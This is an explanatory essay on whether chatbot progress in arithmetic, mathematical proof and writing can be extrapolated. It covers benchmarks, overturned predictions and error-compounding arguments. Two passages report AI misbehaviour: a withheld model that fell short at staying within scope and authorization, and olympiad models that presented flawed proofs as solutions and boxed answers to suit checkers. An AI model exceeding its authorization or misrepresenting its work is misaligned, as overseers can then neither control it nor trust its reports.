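# Chatbots' progress in arithmetic and writing, and whether it can be extrapolated

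## Chatbot generations, the two skills and the question

Chatbots are computer programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on language models, which developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Since 2020 the developers have released new versions at shorter and shorter intervals. Early chatbots often gave a wrong answer when a user asked them to multiply two four-digit numbers, while recent ones solve problems at the level of mathematical research. People disagree about whether chatbots' prose has improved nearly as much.

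People use this record to guess what comes next. A school planning its examinations needs some view of what next year's chatbots will do well, and so does a publisher deciding whether to commission a translator. Most people form that view by looking at the last few versions. In trend extrapolation, the formal version of this method, a forecaster fits a curve to past results and extends it. The question is whether that works for mathematics and for writing, and when an obvious weakness in today's chatbots should be called lasting.

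### How a language model produces text

Before a language model reads anything, another program cuts the text into tokens. A token is often a short word, a fragment of a longer word, or a group of up to three digits. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a candidate for the next place. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. An answer of 300 words takes roughly 400 of these rounds. In symbols, the probability that the model gives to a whole text of n tokens is a product:

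P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise this product for real text from books, websites and computer code.

After this first stage, a model continues whatever text it receives, which is not the same as answering a question. To make a chatbot, developers train it further. Much of this is preference training, which moves the model towards answers preferred by people or by a second model that imitates their judgements. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use training on checkable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right.

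Producing text one token at a time affects how a model does even a small multiplication, such as 47 × 86 = 4,042. A model that answers at once may have to produce the token "404" and then "2" without having written down any partial product. It does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it has to do nearly the whole multiplication while computing the first one. The model can instead write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two. It reads each intermediate result before producing the next token, and no single step is hard. Researchers call this written working "chain of thought". Users of early chatbots often had to ask for it. A reasoning model is a model trained to produce long written working before it answers, sometimes pages of it, which the chatbot may hide from the user.

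When a model uses a tool, it writes a request to a calculator or a few lines of Python, another program carries it out, and the model reads the result as text. Getting the product right then depends little on the model's own ability to multiply, but the model still has to choose the right tool and copy the numbers correctly.

Current products mix these arrangements. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), describes GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, as adjusting its reasoning effort to the complexity of the task. Developers cannot turn off reasoning in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup by the technical blog TecAdmin. So when someone reports that a chatbot got a sum right, it may have answered directly, written out lengthy working, or run a script. Comparing an old version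 with a new one means little without knowing which method each used.

### Releases and generations

A release is a version of a model that its developer makes available to users, and a generation is a release that the developer presents as a major step. GPT-4 came about 34 months after GPT-3, GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5. Releases of all kinds are far more frequent. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, counted 44 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released in 2026 by 18 November, twelve of them in the previous six weeks. A forecast about "the next release" may therefore refer to a model due next month or one due the year after next.

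Many of the 44 were never meant to be the most capable model on the market. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Astra, according to the prices in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Two names can also refer to one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

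The table lists the releases that recur in the debate. The dates for o1 and GPT-5 come from the benchmark records of the research institute Epoch AI. The dates for the late 2026 releases come from the developers' announcements and press reports, including Riley (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters with two cheaper GPT-6*, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

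| Release | Developer | Date | Why it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | Could pick up a task from a few examples in the request |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | Brought chatbots to the general public |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | The usual reference point for later comparisons |
| o1 | OpenAI | Preview September 2024, full version December 2024 | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
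| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Put quick answers and long reasoning under one name |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | First of the GPT-6 generation |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September 2026 | Among the leading models of late 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic's most capable model open to all users |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November 2026 | Google's strongest model at its release |
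| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | OpenAI's newest frontier model |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and was due to give ordinary subscribers access within days, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In early December, the newsletter writer thezvi still considered GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, in *AI #197*.

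No single model clearly leads. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports scores of 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra on an index that combines several tests, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were included. With gaps that small, a different choice of tests could reverse the order.

A later release date also doesn't guarantee a better model for every purpose. thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but a step back in several kinds of usefulness, and went on using mostly Claude Opus 5.5, though this is one heavy user's impression. The list of public releases also omits some models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization".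 A trend based on public releases therefore depends on which models companies chose to sell and when.

### Arithmetic, problem solving and writing

"Good at maths" can refer to two different abilities. Arithmetic is carrying out a stated calculation, which any pocket calculator can do. Mathematical problem solving is finding the method. For example, a problem might ask how many people must be in a room before two of them are certain to share a birth month. The answer is 13, and the only calculation is twelve plus one. The difficulty is in seeing that twelve people could each have a different birth month but a thirteenth would have to share one. At the research level, there may be no number to compute, only a statement to prove, and an expert or a proof-checking program has to check the argument line by line.

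A model may find a clever way to solve a problem and then get a long multiplication wrong, or it may multiply perfectly with a calculator but fail to work out what to multiply. Researchers call this kind of unevenness "jagged intelligence", a phrase that Stanford HAI also uses.

Writing quality is harder to define, because it has at least four parts. Correctness covers grammar, spelling and facts. Organisation is whether the text is in a sensible order and coherent as a whole. Style is word choice and sentence rhythm. Originality is whether the text offers something a reader has not seen many times before. Some of these can improve while others get worse from one release to the next, and averaging them could hide this.

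A text can also seem original until it is compared with others. If a chatbot writes a charming story about a lighthouse keeper, and then writes much the same story for everyone else who asks, each reader may be pleased. The fault appears only when someone compares the stories for output diversity, which is how much the answers to the same open-ended request differ from one another.

A story also has no answer key, so someone has to read and judge it. Because human readers are slow and expensive, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. Developers' own statements about prose tend to be imprecise. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra's documents and slides "read less like AI", according to Bloomberg's report of the launch, and Anthropic wrote that testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable models. Both claims may well be true, but it would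 be hard to plot either on a graph.

### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Even a correct score needs careful interpretation. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone scores about 25 per cent. A model may score higher with tools than without them, or with ten attempts than with one.

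The scoring rule can also make a modest improvement look like a large one. Arithmetic is usually scored by exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that are right in every digit. If a model gets each digit of a 20-digit answer right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). If the rate per digit rises to 99 per cent, exact-match accuracy rises to about 82 per cent.

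Two faults matter especially when comparing releases over time. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated model can score well by recall, and later releases are more exposed because the questions have had longer to spread across the web pages used for training. Saturation occurs when the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Scores then level off whether or not the models are still improving. Researchers respond by writing a harder benchmark, on which scores start low again and can't be read as a continuation of the old ones.

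### Two ways to be wrong

Extrapolating from this record can lead to two errors, the first of which is to project a gain that will stop. Epoch AI wrote beside a set of benchmark results running to September 2025 that growth in capabilities "shows no sign of slowing down". Using that description as a forecast requires assuming that whatever produced the gains will go on producing them. Some causes of improvement work only once. For example, scores may jump when a developer first trains a model to write out its working, but the next release cannot gain from introducing the same change. People can also make this error across skills, when they see rapid progress in mathematics and assume that novel-writing must improve rapidly next.

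The second error is to treat a present weakness as permanent. A failed test shows only that one release failed on those questions, with whatever working and tools the tester allowed. The claim that language models cannot do something also covers models that nobody has built yet, so it needs a reason to expect those to fail as well. Such a reason may exist, but a string of failures is not enough by itself.

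Guarding against one error tends to make a person more prone to the other. Someone who distrusts every rising curve will never be caught out by a plateau, but will be surprised by each new release. The two errors also have different consequences. A translator who makes the first gives up the trade because of a curve that then flattens, while a school that makes the second builds its homework around something chatbots "cannot do" and may find within a year that they can.

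There are three competing views on whether chatbots will overcome their present limits. The first is that these limits will pass, as earlier ones did, with more training, longer step-by-step working and better tools. The second is that some limits follow from what a language model is and how it learns, so new releases can reduce them but not remove them. The third is that progress will be fast where a program can check answers, and slow or uncertain where only a reader can judge them.

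People who hold these positions agree about much of what has happened but disagree about why. In arithmetic, the factual question is whether newer releases have become better at calculating or have mostly learned to write out steps and call a calculator. If it is the latter, someone who believes the limits are built in can say that the old limit remains and chatbots are only working around it. Someone who believes the limits are temporary will reply that the user gets the right answer either way. In mathematical problem solving, they disagree about how much of the rise in scores comes from skill in finding methods and how much from familiarity with the questions. It also matters whether the gains extend to problems where checking is difficult, because the gains should be smaller there if the third position is right.

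For writing, it is unclear even whether readers who don't know which release wrote a text prefer the newer one, and if they do, whether they prefer it for its correctness or for its style and originality. The third position suggests that gains would be mainly in correctness. But no answer can settle much unless human and model judges apply a standard that is consistent enough from year to year to reveal a trend.

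The remaining points concern forecasting itself. One is whether people, who have been making predictions about these systems for years, have more often expected too much or too little. Another is how closely a curve fitted to the releases up to some date, then extended, matches the next release.

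## The case that present limits will pass

People who expect chatbots' present weaknesses to pass point to earlier ones that did. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *My Bet* (2022), where he described a cycle. A company releases a model and shows off what it can do. A critic, usually the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, finds easy tasks that the model fails and concludes that they require real understanding. A bigger model of the same kind then manages them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander advised anyone disappointed by a model to wait a year or two.

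He had tested this on Marcus's own examples. In January 2020 Marcus had published prompts that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, completed absurdly. When a prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander ran nine such prompts on an improved version of GPT-3, along with similar ones of his own in case OpenAI had patched the published examples by hand. The model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. By his count, it also got four and a half right out of six further prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 succeeded at 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

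A run of successes could still be luck, so the view also needs a reason to expect more of them. Its holders point to the inputs. The essayist Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis*, stressed that GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams without any special training for either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a forecast in 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. Better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. Multiplying the two gives the growth in what he calls effective compute:

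10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10 times a year

That would be a 10,000-fold increase over four years. Aschenbrenner expected a larger one, roughly 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He added to this "unhobbling", his word for changes such as preference training, written working and tools, which give users access to abilities a model already has.

The whole argument then has four steps:

1. Scores have risen over many releases.
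2. The computing power, data and training methods behind the rise are still growing or improving.
3. Critics have often said that language models cannot do something, and a later release has soon done it.
4. A weakness in today's chatbots is therefore weak evidence about the next release.

The conclusion may look too quick, but there is a sound point about evidence behind it. A chatbot with a lasting weakness fails the task today, and so does a chatbot whose weakness will be gone in a year. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief:

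odds(lasting | fails today) = odds(lasting) × P(fails today | lasting) / P(fails today | temporary)

Both probabilities on the right are close to one, so today's failure barely changes the odds. A weakness that survives several releases changes them more. If a temporary weakness had an even chance of disappearing at each release, only one in eight would outlast three releases, so surviving three would multiply the odds of a lasting limit by eight. For a weakness that someone found last week, though, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting odds, which people estimate from how similar verdicts turned out in the past.

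### Verdicts that fell, and some that held

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, was initially sceptical of ChatGPT, which had earned a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. In *AI Bet!* (2023), he reasoned that at least 95 per cent of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and he saw little reason to make an exception for this one. He bet $500 against Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI. Barnett wins if an AI that he chooses earns an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan does the marking.

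About three months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He would have expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He did not concede the bet after this first A, but put his remaining chance of winning at 10 to 15 per cent. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, had marked the answers himself and also gave them an A, but wasn't sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win the bet. Because Caplan's blog post about the exam might have been in the training data, he then tried GPT-4 on a new exam. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports a score of 74 out of 90.

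Caplan extrapolated from technologies that had attracted a lot of excitement, most of which disappointed, and Alexander from published failures of language models, most of which newer models had fixed. Their forecasts depended mostly on which set of cases they used, and neither had a rule for choosing between them.

A similarly quick reversal came in mathematics. Reasoning models already matched top human competitors in contests that count only the final number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on full proofs, using the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have trained on them. Each model tried each problem four times. Two experienced olympiad competitors marked every attempt out of seven, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems.

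Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. A version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, 12.6, but it came out after the problems were public. Seven of the eleven models scored 2.0 or less, and the markers found one perfect proof among those models' 168 attempts. The models nearly always presented their attempts as solutions. Flawed logic was the most common fault, and models often tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts at a problem.

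Petrov and colleagues traced some faults to training that rewards answers a program can check. The program looks for a final answer in a marked box, so many models boxed an answer when the problem required a proof. One of them, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition, but then boxed only the number 2. They concluded that current models were far from rigorous olympiad-level reasoning and that existing training methods might not be enough to achieve it.

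In July 2025, about four months after the first tests, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites this announcement and a paper whose title claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had averaged 10.3 out of 42, was capable of gold. If the title is right, some of the change came from how people ran the model and not from a new release. The July contest had different problems, so the two results are not a before and after on one test. The original verdict still stands as a description of the models of March 2025.

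Other verdicts are harder to judge than their retellings suggest. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the 2021 paper that introduced a benchmark of high-school competition problems, said that making models bigger would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning if the trend continued, and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. The best models then solved 5 to 7 per cent of the problems. By mid-2022 the figure was 50 per cent, far above what forecasters had expected, and by 2024 it was over 90. Aschenbrenner treats this as a failed prediction, but the paper's remark was about size alone, and he himself lists written working among the algorithmic improvements that unlock ability. The paper may have been right that new algorithms were needed and wrong only about how long they would take to arrive.

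Before GPT-4 came out, LessWrong users collected predictions in the thread *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* One user said they would be surprised if it could multiply five- or six-digit numbers with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Another extrapolated from GPT-3's results and estimated that five-digit multiplication would take about 400 trillion parameters, over 2,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. The first user later became less sure, because developers can easily generate correct multiplications to train on. A third predicted that GPT-4 would get at least half of the end-of-chapter questions in school science textbooks wrong, provided it had never seen those questions.

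School essays are the clearest example in writing of a limit that passed. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence recalled in 2023 that AI researchers surveyed in mid-2022 had expected it to be years before a machine could write an essay for a high-school history class. ChatGPT could do it within months of the survey.

Steven Landsburg's verdict lasted longer. In the same spring that Caplan gave GPT-4 its As, Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, gave it nine questions from his recent finals, and it scored 4 out of 90. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023), he wrote that his students could stop worrying about an AI program outstripping them any time soon. A year later, the blog Marginal Revolution tried some of the same questions on Claude 3 Opus, by many accounts then the leading model, and reported that it failed too (*Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam*,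 2024).

Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4 he would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected such failures.

| Date of verdict | What the critic or forecaster claimed | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Marcus: GPT-2's simple errors show that training on text alone does not produce understanding | Improved GPT-3 fixed five to seven of nine errors by 2022; the wider claim is still in dispute | *My Bet* |
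| 2021 | MATH authors: size alone is impractical, new algorithms probably necessary | Best score rose from about 5% to 50% by mid-2022, partly through new methods | *From GPT-4 to AGI* |
| Before August 2022 | Forum user: GPT-4 unlikely to pass 90% on five- or six-digit multiplication | Held for GPT-4 when it answered directly | *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* |
| Before August 2022 | Forum user: GPT-4 will miss at least half of unseen school science questions | Doubtful: GPT-4 beat most pupils on high-school exams, but perhaps not on unseen material | *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* |
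| Mid-2022 | Surveyed researchers: a school history essay is years away | Fell within months | Planned Obsolescence |
| 2022 | Marcus: many reasoning failures findable in GPT-4 within a day | Undisputed, so no bet | *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* |
| January 2023 | Caplan: no AI will get As on five of six midterms by January 2029 | Two As by April 2023; the deadline is still ahead | Caplan |
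| April 2023 | Landsburg: no threat to his students any time soon | Held for at least a year | *GPT-4 Fails Economics* |
| March 2025 | Petrov and colleagues: models far from rigorous olympiad proofs | Google announced a gold-level result in July 2025 | Petrov and colleagues |

### Which verdicts people remember

Counting the rows does not give a success rate, because they cover only verdicts that people argued about, and people argue most about the ones that were later overturned. An overturned "cannot" makes a good story, with a named expert and a date, whereas a chatbot that still fails at something a year later gives people little to write about.

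The distortion can be large. Suppose critics issue 100 verdicts, and 40 are overturned within two years. If writers retell nine in ten of the overturned verdicts but only one in ten of the others, a reader will see 36 that were overturned and 6 that were not, and will conclude that 86 per cent of such verdicts are overturned, when the true figure is 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has compiled the full list of verdicts needed to calculate the real ones.

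Some of the remaining failures are on record. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed with Alexander that the models had improved but pointed out that they still failed on some of his examples. In one, a lawyer with a stained suit decides to go to court in a swimming costume, and the improved GPT-3 still had him do so, with excuses. In August 2022, LessWrong users predicted further failures in *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*. After GPT-4's release, someone reported a small failure in the thread, where GPT-4 had been asked to make a word from the letters of "Croatia" and offered "carotid", which needs a "d".

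Test design creates a second selection effect. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, excluded any question that a leading model answered correctly in advance testing (University of Sydney, 2026). GPT-4o therefore began at 2.7 per cent and o1 at 8 per cent, which left scores little room to fall. Some of the original failures will also have been bad luck, so a model of the same ability would get a few of those questions right on another attempt. Later gains still count, but the low starting scores reflect the choice of questions more than models' ability at the time.

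Expectations of improvement can fail too. In spring 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland gave o3 their final exams, and it earned grades from A+ to B. They saw "clear, fixable explanations" for two of its lowest grades. *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (Blair-Stanek and Tobin, 2026) describes repeating the exercise a year later with GPT-5.5. The newer model did not do noticeably better, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* That may be partly because o3's grades were already high. Still, the result does not clearly support a prediction that the next model would improve on the Bs.

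### What the argument needs

The inputs may not keep growing at the same yearly rates, as Aschenbrenner himself acknowledged. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and he estimated that a large web crawl contained about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text soon stops helping. He wrote that progress would plateau without new methods. The preview of o1 came out three months later, and training it to produce long working was a new method of the kind he was counting on. That supports his optimism, though it doesn't guarantee that other new methods will arrive when they are needed.

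Researchers also disagree about whether AI capabilities have been growing exponentially. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) argues that the fastest growth is already over. Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the game-playing program AlphaGo, sees continued exponential growth. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that he compared doubters to people who ignored the early spread of Covid-19. The argument that present limits will pass because earlier verdicts were overturned can hold without exponential growth, since even slow progress may remove a particular weakness, but it is then harder to predict when.

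Past progress is better evidence that current weaknesses will disappear within a few years than that they will disappear in the next release, and it gives little help in guessing which will disappear first. The sceptical essay *GPT-4 prediction*, written before GPT-4, observed that abilities appear in an order that has little to do with how hard they seem to people. For example, GPT-3 needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator.

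The argument depends most on the test measuring the skill in dispute. GPT-4 got an A on Caplan's undergraduate economics exam and almost nothing on Landsburg's. Caplan's marks may explain the difference. GPT-4 earned full marks on two questions about what an author had argued, but its lowest mark, 3 out of 10, was for applying supply and demand to the licensing of car mechanics.

Landsburg's exam consists largely of problems like the mechanics one, and he designs them so that the answer a textbook seems to suggest is wrong. In one, a monopolist sells an apple and a competitive industry sells an equally appealing pear at the same price, and the question is which to buy for the good of society. GPT-4 chose the pear, because monopolies are inefficient. But a monopolist charges more than an extra apple costs to produce, while a competitive price equals the cost of producing an extra pear, so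 at equal prices the apple uses fewer resources.

A commenter under Landsburg's earlier post, *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023), dismissed the second of Caplan's exams as a test of repeating Caplan's opinions back to him. The first exam, at least, required more than that, and GPT-4 earned 15 out of 20 on one of its problems, about comparative advantage. Landsburg's marking was also open to dispute, and he corrected his solutions after readers objected. Even so, someone who doubted that GPT-4 could reason about an unfamiliar economic situation didn't need to change their mind when it passed Caplan's midterm.

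Alexander accepted this limit on his own case. He wrote that Marcus could be right that people have a kind of intelligence no descendant of GPT will match, but that the published failures didn't demonstrate it, since later models fixed most of them. He gave the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. Someone might complain that it answers a second "hello" mid-conversation as if it were the first, and a new version could fix that without being any closer to thinking.

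This matters most for writing. Chatbots soon managed the school essay, which mainly requires correctness and organisation. One of the August 2022 predictions, that GPT-4 would not write a five-page genre story that a human reader couldn't tell from published ones, was about something closer to style and originality. To decide whether that prediction failed, someone would need readers, a set of stories and some agreement on what counts as being fooled. Most of the well-known reversals are in tasks where somebody could mark the answer, so they are much weaker evidence for forecasts about novels than for forecasts about arithmetic.

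The record of past improvement is also a poor reply to a critic who explains why a limit should last. Newport claimed in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters* that models like GPT-4 will never be able to plan, because their architecture passes information forward once and cannot loop back to explore possibilities. Fixed errors about trophies and cookies don't address that claim. A better reply is that a model that writes out its working at length does loop, in a sense, because it reads its earlier steps before writing the next one. Whether that is enough for planning depends on what a language model can compute in a single pass and how reliably it can chain those passes together.

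## The case that some limits are built in

A long calculation gives a language model many chances to slip. People who believe that some limits are built in often begin here, because the trouble seems to come from producing an answer piece by piece, whichever release does it. Suppose a model has a chance p of making an error at each of n steps, and a single error spoils the answer. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

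(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 per cent and the task has 50 steps, the model succeeds about 36 per cent of the time. With half that error rate, it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. Over 500 steps, even the better model succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts, and any error rate above zero makes failure nearly certain on a long enough task. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument in a March 2023 talk that included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time.

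Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from the same assumptions and turned the formula round. They asked how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it correctly drops to a half:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

An error rate of 2 per cent gives 34 steps and 1 per cent gives 69, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. At 0.1 per cent the length is 693 steps. On a benchmark of single steps, going from 2 to 1 per cent error would raise the score only from 98 to 99 per cent, which looks like progress levelling off.

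The formula sets a limit for one model with one error rate. It doesn't determine how fast the error rate falls from release to release, so it doesn't support either side.

### When errors do not simply add up

Both readings hold only if errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to correct. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list that matched five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model was almost always right on the first turn. When it had to answer without writing out its working, the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns.

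Its error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100, and making the models larger did not fix this. A model that predicts likely continuations tends to follow a run of mistakes with another mistake. The simple formula is therefore too optimistic for models like these.

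Qwen3 models that wrote out their working before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Writing out the working also helped with long sums in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle more than six numbers at once. GPT-5, using its reasoning mode, managed 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. If the simple formula held, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models, not as inherent properties of the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all chatbots.

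Correction changes the mathematics more than a lower error rate does. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, argued for built-in limits, but their own version of the formula allows for recovery. If r is the chance at each step of getting from a wrong intermediate result back to a right one, accuracy on a very long task settles at

r / (r + p)

If p is 2 per cent and r is 0.1 per cent, that is about 5 per cent. If r is 18 per cent, it is 90 per cent, however long the task. Dziri and colleagues assumed r was very small because they had in mind lucky accidents, where a wrong input happens to produce the right output. A model that rereads its working and redoes suspicious steps has a better chance of recovering. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, compared failed attempts by GPT-4 with those of a later model and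 found that the later model was much better at adapting to mistakes, while GPT-4 more often repeated actions that had already failed.

Another kind of checking needs no improvement in the model at all. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model answer each step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there are only two candidate answers, the wrong one wins with probability

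pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 2 per cent and a lead of three votes, this is about 0.00085 per cent. The task length with an even chance of success rises from 34 steps to roughly 80,000. Meyerson and colleagues applied the method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle takes just over a million moves with twenty disks, and their system made no errors. The models they used were fairly small and did not use long reasoning.

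Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program solves the same puzzle, and they divided the puzzle into steps themselves. The method works only if the model's most likely answer to each step is the right one. If a model makes the same mistake most of the time, adding votes makes that mistake more certain to win. Voting on finished answers is much less effective than voting on steps, and Sinha and colleagues found that voting on finished answers helped only marginally. A short story is hard to divide into steps, and two good versions of the next sentence would hardly ever match.

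Researchers have not settled whether the error rate stays constant on longer practical tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent would then reach 80 per cent success on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In METR's measurements, those tasks were only a quarter to a sixth as long. After Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allowed the rate to change, Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the risk of failure falls during a task.

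Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such curves cannot establish this. Suppose half the tasks have an error rate of 1 per cent per step and the other half 10 per cent. The average rate among tasks still running falls from 5.5 per cent at the start to about 1 per cent after 50 steps, because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by then, although the risk within each task never changed. Zhao then used repeated attempts at the same tasks and found results for five leading models that suggested the risk rises during at least part of a task. But that finding relied on assumptions that could not be verified from the data, and a newer version of the data gave a less clear answer.

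### Whether models learn to multiply

Dziri and colleagues also argued that the errors occur because models match pieces of a problem to similar pieces seen in training and never learn the general procedure. ChatGPT got 55 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59 per cent. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps.

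Some digits of a product are easy to get without doing the full multiplication. The last digit of 47 × 86 must be 2, because 7 × 6 ends in 2, and the first digits of the two numbers narrow down the first digit of the answer. Dziri and colleagues found that models had learned shortcuts of this kind. When they checked the written working behind correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from the training examples, they found at least one error in 82.3 per cent of cases.

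Marcus, in *Math is hard*, made the same complaint about MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. MathGLM got 85 per cent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5 per cent for ChatGPT and 100 per cent for a pocket calculator, and it did worse as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that the model works by similarity to its training examples and never learns the procedure for multiplying. In the early 1990s, he and the psychologist Steven Pinker had said nearly the same about how earlier neural networks formed English past tenses.

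Falling accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A person who knows long multiplication but gets 2 per cent of the steps wrong would also do worse as the numbers grew, and would solve only 36 per cent of 50-step problems correctly. The errors in the working are better evidence, since someone following the procedure would rarely reach the right answer through wrong steps. But those errors come from one version of GPT-3 after one kind of training, and Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that their budget and limited access to larger models kept them from taking the experiments further.

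They also acknowledged that transformers can, in principle, express all the tasks they tested. Some setting of the parameters would multiply correctly, but training had failed to find it. That is more hopeful than if transformers could not represent multiplication at all.

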